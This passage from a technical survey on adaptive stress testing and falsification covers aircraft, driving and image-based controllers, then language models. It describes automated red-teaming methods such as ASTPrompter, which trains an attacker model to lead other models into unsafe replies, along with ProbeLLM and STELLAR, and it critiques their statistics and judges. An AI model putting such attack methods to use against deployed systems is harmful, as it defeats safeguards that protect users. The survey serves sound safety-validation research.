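A failure has a negative $d$, so larger errors score higher and the search rewards severity as well as likelihood. But the factor of 100 works as a bonus only when $\log p - d$ is positive. For example, a plan with a log-likelihood of −250 fails and scores about −18,000 if its largest error is 20 feet, but is safe and scores about −480 if the error is 1 foot. At this likelihood, a failure outscores that safe plan only when its error exceeds roughly 120 feet. The search therefore avoids small failures and favours very large ones. Adding a constant, as in the original AST reward, would not have this effect.

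Moss and colleagues planned routes from San Francisco to Los Angeles and compared the tree search with three baselines. The first drew routes at random from the same distribution. The second, the cross-entropy method, started with waypoints only about 1 nautical mile apart instead of 50. The third sampled routes from a navigation database, as the developers had been doing to look for failures.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
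|---|---|---|
| Navigation database | 0 | None |
| Random plans | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

Many of the 4,394 failures are near-duplicates, because after about 500 runs the search mostly repeated earlier failures with small changes. The number of runs needed to find the first failure is a better comparison, and the tree search needed about half as many as random sampling. This modest advantage comes from a single experiment and could be luck.

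Moss and colleagues also conclude that the tree search found failures 13 times as likely as those from random plans, but the evidence for this is weak. (Their printed formula divides one log-likelihood by another, but the reported values, one of which is $4.5 \times 10^{-161}$, make sense only as ratios of likelihoods.) A factor of 13 is a difference of 2.6 in log-likelihood. A plan consists of 48 random numbers, so the log-likelihoods of ordinary plans have a standard deviation of about 4.9. The average for random plans comes from only five failures, so its standard error is about 2.2, nearly as large as the difference.

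The failures were still useful to the developers. Many come from two identical waypoints in a row. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, notes that duplicates don't always cause a failure and that the neighbouring waypoints matter too. Only the tree search found failures with waypoints that were close together but not identical. In one, two waypoints are about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn continues about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. A check for duplicate waypoints would miss that case. Moss gave the engineers input files that reproduce the failures exactly, but the engineers would still have to run the complete flight management system to find out whether such an error affects the aircraft.

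### Simulating only the part that changes

Many tests in an expensive simulator repeat work because they begin the same way as an earlier test. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues avoid this repetition in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (May 2026). They test a neural network that uses laser scans of the area ahead to steer a simulated car along a winding track with three round obstacles. They search for obstacle positions that make the car crash. Unlike the disturbances in AST, the obstacles stay in place throughout a run.

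The search keeps a tree of complete simulated runs. To create a new test, it picks an old run, moves one or more obstacles, and finds the first moment when the car's sensor would have detected the change. Up to that moment, the network receives the same scans and gives the same commands, so that part of the old run remains valid. For example, if the search moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car drives exactly as before until the obstacle's old or new position comes into range.

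To find that moment, the program goes through the car's stored positions, generates a new scan at each one and compares it with the old scan. This takes less computation than rerunning the simulation, because the program doesn't have to simulate the car's movement or run the network. If the tester knows the sensor's range and angle, a geometric check can replace the scans.

The simulator then has to restart from the car's stored state at that moment. In this example, the state is the car's position, heading, steering angle and speed. The tester doesn't need access to the network's weights. The mathematical model of the network has no memory, but a controller with memory would also need its memory restored. If the simulator couldn't restore that memory, the tester could rebuild it by feeding the stored scans through the controller, much as Salimans and Chen did with their recurrent network.

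Elimelech and colleagues ran each method 20 times on tracks of three lengths. The table shows the averages for the longest track. A control loop is one cycle in which the network reads a scan and issues a command, so the number of loops measures the total length of simulation. The last column shows the number of loops divided by the number of tests.

| Method | Uses a distance to failure | Tests | Control loops | Loops per test |
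|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | No | 240 | 21,726 | 91 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 156 | 14,411 | 92 |
| Tree with random choices | No | 197 | 12,673 | 64 |
| Tree that always extends the closest run | Yes | 143 | 10,372 | 73 |
| Simplified rapidly exploring random tree | Yes | 110 | 7,518 | 68 |

The best method needed about a third as much simulation as random placement. Most of that reduction came from running fewer tests, which doesn't require the simulator to restore saved states. Partial simulation made each test about 25% shorter. Without saved states, 110 full-length tests would take about 10,000 loops, still less than half the total for random placement.

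Like AST without a miss distance, the tree with random choices had no measure of how close a run came to failure. It needed only 18% fewer tests than random placement, but 42% less simulation, because it reused much of each run. On the shortest track, it needed more tests and more simulation than random placement. Reuse helps most when runs are long and changes often come late.

This search treats every arrangement of obstacles as equally acceptable, so it does falsification, looking for any failure rather than the most likely one. AST can make the same saving more easily, because changing a disturbance at step 30 can't affect the first 29 steps. The solver can restart from step 30 without comparing scans, provided that the simulator can restore the state at that point.

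## Stress testing image-based controllers and language models

Engineers wrote or computed the logic of most systems tested so far. TCAS and the crosswalk driver follow fixed rules, ACAS X looks up its advisories in tables that its developers computed by optimisation, and the flight management software is conventional code. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists deep reinforcement learning policies among the driving controllers that researchers have tested with AST, but the best-known results, such as the deadlock between three aircraft, come from systems with designed logic. These results are weak evidence about a neural network that steers by camera or a language model that answers in text, because such systems take inputs with far more dimensions than the crosswalk's six and nobody wrote the rules that connect their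 inputs to their outputs.

### Steering an aircraft off a taxiway

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a network that keeps a small aircraft on a taxiway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and a camera on its right wing takes one picture per second. The software shrinks each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1. A network with 32 hidden units estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, $d$, and its heading, $\theta$, and a fixed formula turns them into a rudder command, $0.015d + 0.008\theta$. In 400 ordinary simulations that varied the clouds, time of day and starting position, the aircraft was at most about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The paper defines failure as straying more than 10 metres from the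 centreline.

A disturbance here is a change to the picture, which takes 128 numbers per step. A tree search can't explore that many, so the solver picks only one number, $\delta$, the most that any pixel may change. A separate program, Marabou, then finds the pattern of changes $\tilde{x}$ within that limit that moves the network's output $f$ furthest in the chosen direction:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}} \; f(x + \tilde{x}) - f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} \rVert_\infty \le \delta.$$

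Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, can only settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether any pattern within the limit changes the rudder command by at least 0.1. To find the largest possible change, Julian and colleagues ran ten such queries in parallel and narrowed the range until they knew the value to within 0.003.

The paper describes the simulator as a black box, but the test has more access than the ACAS X work had. Marabou needs the controller's weights, and the solver can load a simulator state and step forward from it.

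They tested only one controller network, using tree search and deep Q-learning as solvers. Deep Q-learning trains a second neural network to estimate the value of each disturbance in each state. At every step, the solver chooses a disturbance from a short list of values between $-\delta_{\max}$ and $+\delta_{\max}$, where the sign sets the direction.

| Solver | Choices per step | Largest pixel change | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
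|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 | 0.027 | No failure | None |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| Tree search | 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| Tree search | 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 2 | 0.035 | 28 | −197.2 |
| Deep Q-learning | 6 | 0.035 | 27 | −166.7 |

Changing each pixel by 2.8% of the brightness range is therefore enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. The failure at 0.035 is more interesting. Pushing the aircraft left at every step isn't enough at that limit, but the search found that turning it right first and then sharply left is. In the reconstructed pictures, the disturbances darken the taxiway's edge lines, and the aircraft crosses the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the gap mattered, so they replayed the same policy from different points along the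 taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes. An engineer can use this finding to improve the controller, for example by adding training pictures taken over the gaps.

The likelihoods are less convincing. The disturbance model is a Gaussian on $\delta$ alone, and the published scores fit a standard deviation of 0.01, so every failure in the two-choice searches needs a disturbance of 2.8 to 4 standard deviations at every step. Because the model ignores the pattern, it treats the worst possible pattern as no rarer than random noise of the same size, yet random noise is nearly harmless. When the best of 5,000 random patterns per step replaced Marabou's, the aircraft never went more than 5 metres from the centreline.

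The solvers also missed likelier failures, even in a problem this small. The six choices include both of the two-choice values, so the six-choice tree search could have found the path that scored −147.9, but it returned one that scored −249.5. Even after correcting for the longer run, the returned path is about $10^{34}$ times less likely under the model.

### Camera tests since 2020

The taxiway study is now mostly of historical interest because its method depends on a verification tool that can handle a network with 32 hidden units but not one with millions. More recent perception tests apply a fixed set of perturbations and measure how much performance degrades. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) compared many kinds of perturbation on two driver-assistance tasks, and every kind exposed failures, both in the network alone and in the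 complete system. *PerturbationDrive* (2026) collects noise, blur, weather overlays and similar effects in a software library. Each test has a set type, intensity and random seed, so an engineer can repeat it exactly.

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) is the most useful of these studies for judging AST because it compares tests on stored data with tests on a vehicle's computing hardware and on a full-size autonomous vehicle in motion. Results from the stored data often failed to carry over. Some perturbations that looked mild on stored data caused lane departures or collisions in closed-loop driving, where each steering decision changes the next image. Others badly worsened the network's scores but had little visible effect on the driving. These results support AST's basic design, which judges a whole run rather than a single input.

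In November 2026, *LIBERO-MOR* extended perturbation tests to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It perturbs one thing at a time, such as the images, the instruction or the robot's commands, and keeps the task and seed the same, so any drop in success can be traced to that change. A search can instead vary the disturbance during a run, which lets it find failures like the swing across the taxiway. That swing happens only because the disturbance changes direction partway through, so a test that pushes one way throughout would miss it.

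### What each part becomes for a language model

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random. The parts of AST apply to this process as follows.

| Part of AST | At the crosswalk | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Accelerations and sensor errors | A prompt, or a change to one |
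| Disturbance model | Gaussian distributions | The probability of that text |
| Failure flag | A collision | A classifier or a second model, called a judge, marks the reply as unsafe or wrong |
| Miss distance | Metres between car and pedestrian | The classifier's or judge's score |
| Internals of the tested system | Driving rules and tracking filter | Weights, activations and token probabilities |
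| Replay | Repeat the disturbances | Repeat the prompts and the random draws |

Hidden memory is a smaller problem for language models than it was for ACAS X. A plain language model computes each reply from its weights, the conversation so far and a random draw. The weights are fixed, so a solver that can read the whole conversation knows everything that varies except the draw, and the text determines the activations. Commercial products are less open because they may add instructions, stored memories or search results that the tester can't see.

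Likelihood is harder. The log-probability of a prompt with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ after a conversation $c$ is

$$\log p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

so the search needs a probability for every token. A closed service may offer only the text that its model writes. But the probability of a prompt doesn't have to come from the tested model. A tester could score prompts with a different, open model, or one fitted to real users' messages, which might be a better model of how people write anyway.

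Replaying a failure exactly requires control of the model's random draws, which many services don't offer. Even a prompt stored word for word may no longer trigger the failure after the provider updates the model. Randomness also affects what counts as a failure, because the same prompt may fail on some tries and not on others. Suppose a search tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each prompt fails 2% of the time. The search will report about 20 prompts as failures, even though they are no worse than the other 980. Running each reported prompt several more times would reveal this.

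### ASTPrompter: likely text as a goal

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, kept the likelihood goal. They train one language model, the attacker, to continue an ordinary conversation in a way that leads another model to produce unsafe text. Their reason for wanting likely text is practical: ordinary-sounding prompts are harder to filter out and more likely to come up in harmless use. With $a$ as the attacker's text, $s$ as the conversation before it and $s'$ as the tested model's reply, the reward is

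$$R = \alpha\, u(s') + \zeta\, u(a, s') + \gamma\, \frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{\text{length of } a}.$$

Here $u$ is the unsafety score, between 0 and 1, from the classifier Llama Guard 3. The first term scores the reply alone, and the second scores it together with the attacker's text. The last term uses the tested model's token probabilities, so training the attacker requires access to those probabilities but not to the model's weights.

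Each round of training starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker writes two continuations, the tested model replies to both, and the reward determines which continuation was better. Repeating this from each branch produces a small tree of conversations. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write the better continuations.

Unlike the original AST reward, this one has no large bonus for a failure, so the attacker trades unsafety against likelihood at a rate that the user sets with $\gamma$. It also divides the log-probability by the length of the text. A 40-token text then gets the same likelihood score as a 20-token text with the same average log-probability per token, although the longer text is far less probable as a whole. ASTPrompter therefore searches for fluent, unsurprising attacks rather than strictly for the most likely failure.

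Hardy and colleagues compared it with four alternatives on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Lower values in the middle column mean the text is more likely.

| Source of the prompts | Average negative log-probability per token | Replies classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on a set of known prompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 4.42 | 5.7% |
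| Human-written attack prompts | 4.28 | 3.0% |
| Untrained copy of the model | 3.07 | 2.6% |

The abstract reports a success rate 5.1 times as high with inputs 2.1 times as likely, but no single comparison in the table shows both. The first factor compares ASTPrompter with the fine-tuned attacker, whose text was slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The second compares it with AdvPrompter and applies to each token, so a ten-token prompt would be about 1,800 times as likely. The paper also describes the attacks as almost as likely as ordinary text, but at a log-probability difference of 0.6 per token, a 20-token attack is about 160,000 times less likely than typical text from the untrained model. The increase in unsafe replies is large enough to be convincing, even though each result comes from a single training run.

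Each of four attackers was trained against a copy of itself and then tested on all four models to see whether its attacks transfer. The table gives the average unsafety score of the replies.

| Tested model | Llama attacker | Mistral attacker | Qwen attacker | TinyLlama attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.227 | 0.701 | 0.231 | 0.070 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.205 | 0.758 | 0.217 | 0.059 |
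| Qwen 7B | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.249 | 0.069 |
| TinyLlama | 0.223 | 0.661 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

The paper calls a test white-box if the attacker trained against the same model it later attacks, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of reading weights or activations. Training against the target hardly helped, since the four pairs in which the attacker had done so average 0.33 and the other twelve average 0.30.

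The scores vary almost entirely by attacker. The Mistral attacker gets high scores from every model and the TinyLlama attacker gets low ones, while scores differ little between the four tested models. According to the paper, Mistral's score may reflect a lack of safety measures in its original training. If so, that lack affects what Mistral writes as an attacker, since as a target it was no easier to break than the others. A developer couldn't use these scores to decide which of the four models is safest.

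All four were base models that had not been trained to act as assistants, so the results don't carry over directly to chat products. Hardy and colleagues intend the attacks partly as training material. When they trained GPT-2, a much older model, to avoid the attacker's style of text, its own replies scored about half as unsafe. The score for the whole exchange fell by only 12% to 15%, because the attacker's side was still unsafe.

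### Language models that drive

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2025) applies AST to language models that choose a car's next move on a simulated highway. The model reads a description of the traffic and answers with one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on. The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes only the description, for example by removing the speeds, adding sensor noise, shuffling the order of the details or asking for a more aggressive driving style. Two driving styles, 15 combinations of sensor data and three further on-off choices give 240 versions of each prompt.

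For each version, they sampled five replies and computed an undesirability score $U$. In some searches $U$ was the disagreement among the five replies, and in others it was the harm the chosen actions would do in the simulator. The reward for each change to the prompt is

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k).$$

These differences add up to the $U$ of the final version, so the search looks for the worst final version. There is no likelihood term, although they note that a tester could add one that penalises rarer sensor faults. As they ran it, the method is falsification when $U$ measures harm and a search for indecision when $U$ measures disagreement. Indecision may be reasonable when the model has lost its speed data.

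The search caches the first five replies to each version and reuses them whenever it returns to that version. This keeps the tree consistent without controlling the model's randomness, but it doesn't make the failures repeatable, because a new call to the model can give a different answer.

Testing all 240 versions in 20 traffic scenes takes 24,000 calls, which can cost over $100, so Chakraborty and colleagues also ran smaller tree searches that visited about 60 versions per scene. They conclude that these searches are efficient, but their figures suggest otherwise. The models gave more than two different answers to about 45% of the versions in the full searches and 43% to 47% in the smaller ones. Picking 60 versions at random should also give about 45%, so the tree search doesn't seem to have steered toward the bad versions.

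The comparison between models is more informative. Llama 3.2 (three billion parameters) was inconsistent in about 60% of versions, and Qwen 3 (eight billion) in about 24%. Predictions from the stored trees of when a model would be undecided in new scenes scored between 45 and 88, depending on the model and the size of the search, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Prompts chosen for harm caused crashes when Qwen drove complete episodes, but not consistently.

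Each test covers a single decision, and the depth of the tree counts edits to one prompt, not steps in time. This search therefore could not find a failure that builds up over several moves, such as the swing across the taxiway. Chakraborty and colleagues list combining the two kinds of search as future work.

### Searches that drop likelihood

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses a tree search much like the one in AST but rewards only failures. Each node is a question together with a reference answer and the tested model's reply. The search prioritizes nodes whose follow-up questions have often produced wrong answers, and it switches between trying new topics and making small changes to a question that has already caused an error. Another language model writes the questions and can run code or search the web to establish the right answers. Afterwards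 the program groups similar errors and describes what they have in common.

ProbeLLM found error rates of 71% to 90% for Llama-3.1 8B, using 100 questions for each of five starting benchmarks. Two earlier methods reached 35% to 67% on the same model. Across a series of OpenAI models, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups fell from 16 to 5.

These rates come from questions that the search selected for causing errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. One of the remaining groups for GPT-5.2 concerns hyperfine splitting in spectroscopy. Very few users will ever ask about that, but a search without a likelihood term gives an error there the same weight as an error in everyday arithmetic.

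*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) also searches for any failure. It describes a prompt by features such as topic, politeness, slang and missing words. An evolutionary algorithm recombines the feature sets that have produced the worst replies, and a language model turns each set into a sentence. STELLAR was tested on systems including BMW's in-car navigation assistant and found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the baselines.

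Like AST, an evolutionary search that rewards only bad replies tends to find the same failure repeatedly. The follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), therefore describes a search that also rewards distance from failures already found and regularly replaces some of the harmless prompts with new ones. The experiments included over a million tests on five systems. For GPT-5 in the open-source navigation assistant, the original method found an average of 209 failures per run, the two diverse versions found 116 and 128, and random prompts found 56.

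To measure variety, they clustered all the failures and sampled the same number from each method. The original search covered 72% of the clusters, the diverse versions covered 77% and 78%, and random prompts covered 78%. The diverse search therefore finds more failures than random testing in most set-ups, and those failures are about as varied. In BMW's car-control prototype, guided search did significantly better than random prompts with only one of three models.

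ASTPrompter is the only method in this part of the literature that includes the probability of the text in its objective. The others may be better for a developer who wants a list of things to fix, but their results can't be ranked by how soon users are likely to run into them.

### When the judge is wrong

An automatic judge of text is less reliable than a simulator's check for whether two cars have touched, and each good reply it marks as bad is a false failure. Suppose 5% of replies are bad, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 replies, it flags 45 bad ones and about 48 good ones, so about half the reported failures are false. This share grows as the tested model improves, reaching about 85% when only 1% of replies are bad.

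A search can make the judge's errors even more common. The judge supplies the reward, so text that it wrongly marks as a failure scores as well as a real failure, and the search will look for more of it. Hardy and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both to train the attacker and to count successes, so their 39% success rate would include any such errors.

The STELLAR studies used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad replies it catches, was 0.79 for safety and 0.71 for navigation. If those two shares were equal, about a fifth of the safety flags and nearly a third of the navigation flags would be wrong on the test data. In the later car-control tests, the F1 score was 0.96. The definition of failure adds to the problem in the navigation tests. A reply fails if its quality score is below 0.75, and that score weights relevance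 at 0.55, brevity at 0.30 and offering a next step at 0.15. A fully relevant and helpful reply that is very wordy scores 0.70, so it counts as a failure.

Huang and colleagues were more careful. Every question has a reference answer, and people checked a sample. These reviewers agreed with the judge in every case, but they found only about 94% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6% all produced false failures, those failures would make up about a twelfth of GPT-3.5's errors and about a fifth of GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's error rate also depended on which model wrote the questions. It was 32% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% with Llama 3.3, a weaker model. Huang and colleagues take the higher rates as a sign that ProbeLLM works with different question writers, but wrong reference answers from the weaker writer would produce the same increase.

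False failures resemble the spurious ones that a simplified driving simulator produces, and a tester can handle them in much the same way, by using the fast judge during the search and then checking the failures it found with a slower, more reliable method. For text, that means running each prompt several times, scoring the replies with a judge not used in the search, and having people read a sample. It also means reading some of the replies that passed, because the search isn't guided toward kinds of failure that its judge misses.

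## What a search can and cannot guarantee

A reported failure is the easiest result to check. The tester resets the simulator, replays the stored seeds or disturbances, and sees whether the accident recurs. If it does, the simulated system can fail, however many other runs end safely.

Safe runs prove much less, as the definitions in the ship study by Sitorus and colleagues make clear. Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $\mathcal{P}$ for all its possible parameter values, $\mathcal{I}$ for all its possible inputs and $\Phi$ for the resulting behaviour. *Verification* proves that the requirement $\Psi$ holds everywhere:

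$$\Phi(\mathcal{M}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{I}) \models \Psi.$$

*Testing* checks the same thing for a finite set of parameter values and inputs. One failing run disproves the general statement, but even a million safe runs show only that it holds for the cases tested.

A single run can refute only a *safety property*, which states that something bad never happens. Corso and colleagues contrast this with a *liveness property*, which states that something good eventually happens. A car that hasn't reached its destination after an hour may still arrive, so no finite run can refute the claim that it eventually will. A tester can make the claim refutable by adding a deadline.

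A failure also depends on where the run began. In one of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues published, the aircraft start in an unlikely position and then turn toward each other. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether aircraft could normally get into that position, so the simulated failure may not occur in real flight.

### When a search finds nothing

In Sitorus and colleagues' account of safety validation, a system counts as safe if a finite exploration finds no failure, or if its estimated failure probability is low enough. The first criterion is too weak for an adaptive search, which can miss failures because they are too rare for the number of runs, because the reward led the solver away from them, or because the solver had poor settings.

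The test of a commercial truck planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* shows how much the solver's settings matter. A vehicle merges into the truck's lane, and the solver adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With a learning rate of 0.0003, 96% of the runs in a 300-run trial ended in a collision. With the same planner and a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.00005, only 3% did. A slightly worse setting might have produced no collisions, even though the planner can fail.

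Tree search has a guarantee, but only in the limit. Lee and colleagues write that tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimal solution as the number of iterations grows. For AST, this requires several conditions:

- The same seeds always reproduce the same run.
- The solver keeps adding new seeds at every node and keeps returning to old ones.
- The most likely failure has the highest reward, which depends on the failure bonus.
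- Failing paths close to the most likely one have a probability above zero under the disturbance model.

Plain random simulation has much the same guarantee. If a failure has any chance of occurring, random runs will eventually include it. Convergence in the limit therefore doesn't distinguish a good search from a bad one or show how long to wait. With 32-bit seeds and 50 steps, there are about $10^{481}$ possible lists of seeds, and the ACAS X searches tried between 1,000 and 3,000 of them per encounter.

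Neural solvers usually lack even this guarantee. They improve a policy by small changes, so they can stop at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse. Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian who steps out very early or very late, but passes safely if the pedestrian steps out in between. A solver whose policy has learned to send the pedestrian out late will refine the late collision. To find the early one, the solver would have to pass through policies that cause no collision.

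A search that has found one kind of failure may have missed others. Lipkis and Agogino point out that, with enough training, the best solutions in AST all become minor variations of the optimum. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes the same tendency in falsification methods, which often converge on a single type of failure.

A search that finds no failures is better evidence that none exist if the same solver, with the same settings, has found a comparable fault planted in the same simulator. This doesn't give a probability, but it shows that the solver can find faults of that kind there.

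### The most likely failure and the total risk

Koren and colleagues derive a bound from the most likely failure. The bound holds only if the solver has found the true optimum, and a solver can return thousands of failures without finding it.

In the truck test, for example, the researchers took 300 failures from the trained AST solver and used principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the variation among them. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and reconstructed a typical sequence of errors for each. To cause a collision, the errors have to shift the other vehicle's apparent position to the left. But the AST solver also shifted it to the right beforehand, which was unnecessary and made the path less likely.

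DiFS, the competing method in that test, found failures with an average log-density of −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. Both log-densities are summed only up to the collision, so run length would explain the gap only if AST's runs were roughly twice as long. A bound based on the AST failures would probably have been far too low.

Even if a search finds the most likely failing path, that path's probability doesn't bound the total risk, and fixing that failure may hardly reduce that risk. If the path has a probability of 0.000001 and 100,000 other failing paths have 0.00000001 each, the total is about 0.001, and the most likely path accounts for about a thousandth of it.

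Continuous disturbances can make the difference much larger. A crosswalk run with one pedestrian consists of 300 random numbers. Rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare two imaginary systems:

- System A fails when one particular weighted sum of the numbers, also scaled to a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 5. It fails about once in 3.5 million runs.
- System B fails when the square root of the sum of all 300 squares exceeds 5. In an ordinary run this is about 17, so the system fails practically every time.

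In both systems, the failing path closest to the average is at a distance of 5, so their most likely failures have the same density, and a perfect AST search would give them the same score.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake a tiny density for a sign of very low risk. Densities can rank two failing paths of the same length, but they don't show which kind of failure is more common, because that depends on how many similar paths also fail.

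### Why failure counts are not failure rates

The truck researchers tested the same planner with the same noise model in three ways.

| Method | Runs | Share that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| AST, after training | 300 | 94.6% |
| DiFS, after training | 300 | 3.1% |

Only the first row estimates how often the planner would crash if its sensors behaved as the noise model assumes. The other two rows measure how well each method causes collisions. The share of encounters in which the ACAS X searches found a near collision and NASA's 97% for small drones also measure how well the search worked.

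An adaptive search chooses each run based on the results of earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor drawn from the disturbance model. If a solver finds one failure and then produces 280 variations of it, the tester has learned about only one failure. A system with a higher failure count isn't necessarily less safe, because the solver may have learned faster against it. Testers can compare systems' safety using random runs instead. A standard rule-based driver crashed in 40.1% of these, so the commercial planner was clearly better in this scenario.

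### What independent random runs establish

If the failure probability is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all end safely is $(1-p)^N$. To reject a failure probability of $p_0$ or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough safe runs to make this chance at most 5%:

$$(1-p_0)^N \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{3}{p_0}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.0001$, this takes about 30,000 runs. The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure probability of 0.0001 or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty.

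The survey by Corso and colleagues instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can be from its true value:

$$\Pr[P_{\text{fail}} \ge p_0] \le 2e^{-2Np_0^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side of the bound to 0.05 gives $N = \ln 40 / (2p_0^2)$, or about 184 million runs for the same threshold. The bound is valid but very loose for rare failures, because it allows for outcomes that vary as much as a coin toss. It gets looser as the threshold falls.

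| Failure probability to rule out | Safe runs needed, exact formula | Safe runs needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 184 million |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 1.8 trillion |

The 2,000 safe runs of the truck planner therefore put its failure probability below about 0.15%, within this scenario and noise model. These runs took 26 hours. At the same speed, lowering the bound to 0.01% would take just over two weeks of safe runs, and lowering it to 0.0001% would take four and a half years.

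Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for road tests. New York's taxis drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as good. After 122.8 million such miles, the confidence would be 60%. They call these distances optimistic because the calculation assumes that the test miles are representative and that crashes are independent.

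A count of safe runs applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If developers change the planner after 20,000 safe runs, those runs don't count toward the new version unless the developers can argue that the change can't have introduced a fault.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found that random testing can miss a learned agent's failures entirely, and that using as much computation for testing as for training is sometimes not enough to find them.

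### Importance sampling

NASA's estimate for the runway problem used *importance sampling*, which makes failures common and corrects for this with weights. The tester draws $N$ runs from a *proposal distribution* $q$ instead of the real disturbance model $p$. If $k$ of the runs fail, the estimated failure probability is

$$\frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}{N}, \qquad \text{with} \quad w_j = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_j)}{q(\mathbf{x}_j)}$$

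as the weight of the $j$-th failing run. The estimate is correct on average if $q$ gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

For example, suppose a drone crashes only if its altimeter drops out in three successive steps. Each dropout has a probability of 0.01, independently of the others, so the failure probability is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. The tester raises the probability of each dropout to 0.5. One run in eight now ends in a crash, and each crash has a weight of

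$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.5}\right)^3 = 0.000008.$$

If 125 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is $125 \times 0.000008 / 1{,}000$, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 8%. Plain random simulation would need about 143 million runs to be as precise.

Now suppose the drone has a second, unknown fault. It also crashes if its satellite receiver freezes, which has a probability of 0.00001 per run. The true failure probability is then about 0.000011, but there is a 99% chance that 1,000 runs won't include a freeze. If they don't, the estimate stays near 0.000001 and the standard error stays near 8%, so the result looks precise but is eleven times too low.

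In the other 1% of cases, the estimate can be far too high. If a freeze occurs in a run without dropouts, that run has a weight of $(0.99/0.5)^3$, or about 7.8, and raises the estimate to about 0.008, 700 times the true value. The estimates are right on average only because a few very high ones offset many that are too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem *under-coverage*. It uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a rare kind of output, such as a harmful reply. It warns that an estimate can collapse even when the proposal distribution makes the rare event more frequent.

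Corso and colleagues note that very large weights are a warning sign and that a tester can limit them by changing the proposal distribution where they occur. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining the estimate with one from plain random runs to reduce the harm from a bad proposal. These precautions help with failures that sometimes appear in the sample, but the tester has no weight to inspect for a failure that never appears.

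### Using an adversarial search to guide the sampling

The best proposal distribution is the distribution of failing runs itself:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

With this proposal, every run fails and has the same weight, so the estimate has no error. A tester can't construct it directly, because it contains the probability the tester is trying to find. But Lipkis and Agogino observe that the proposal's peak is the most likely failure, which is what AST searches for. The mixture described earlier therefore centres most disturbances on the choices of an AST policy.

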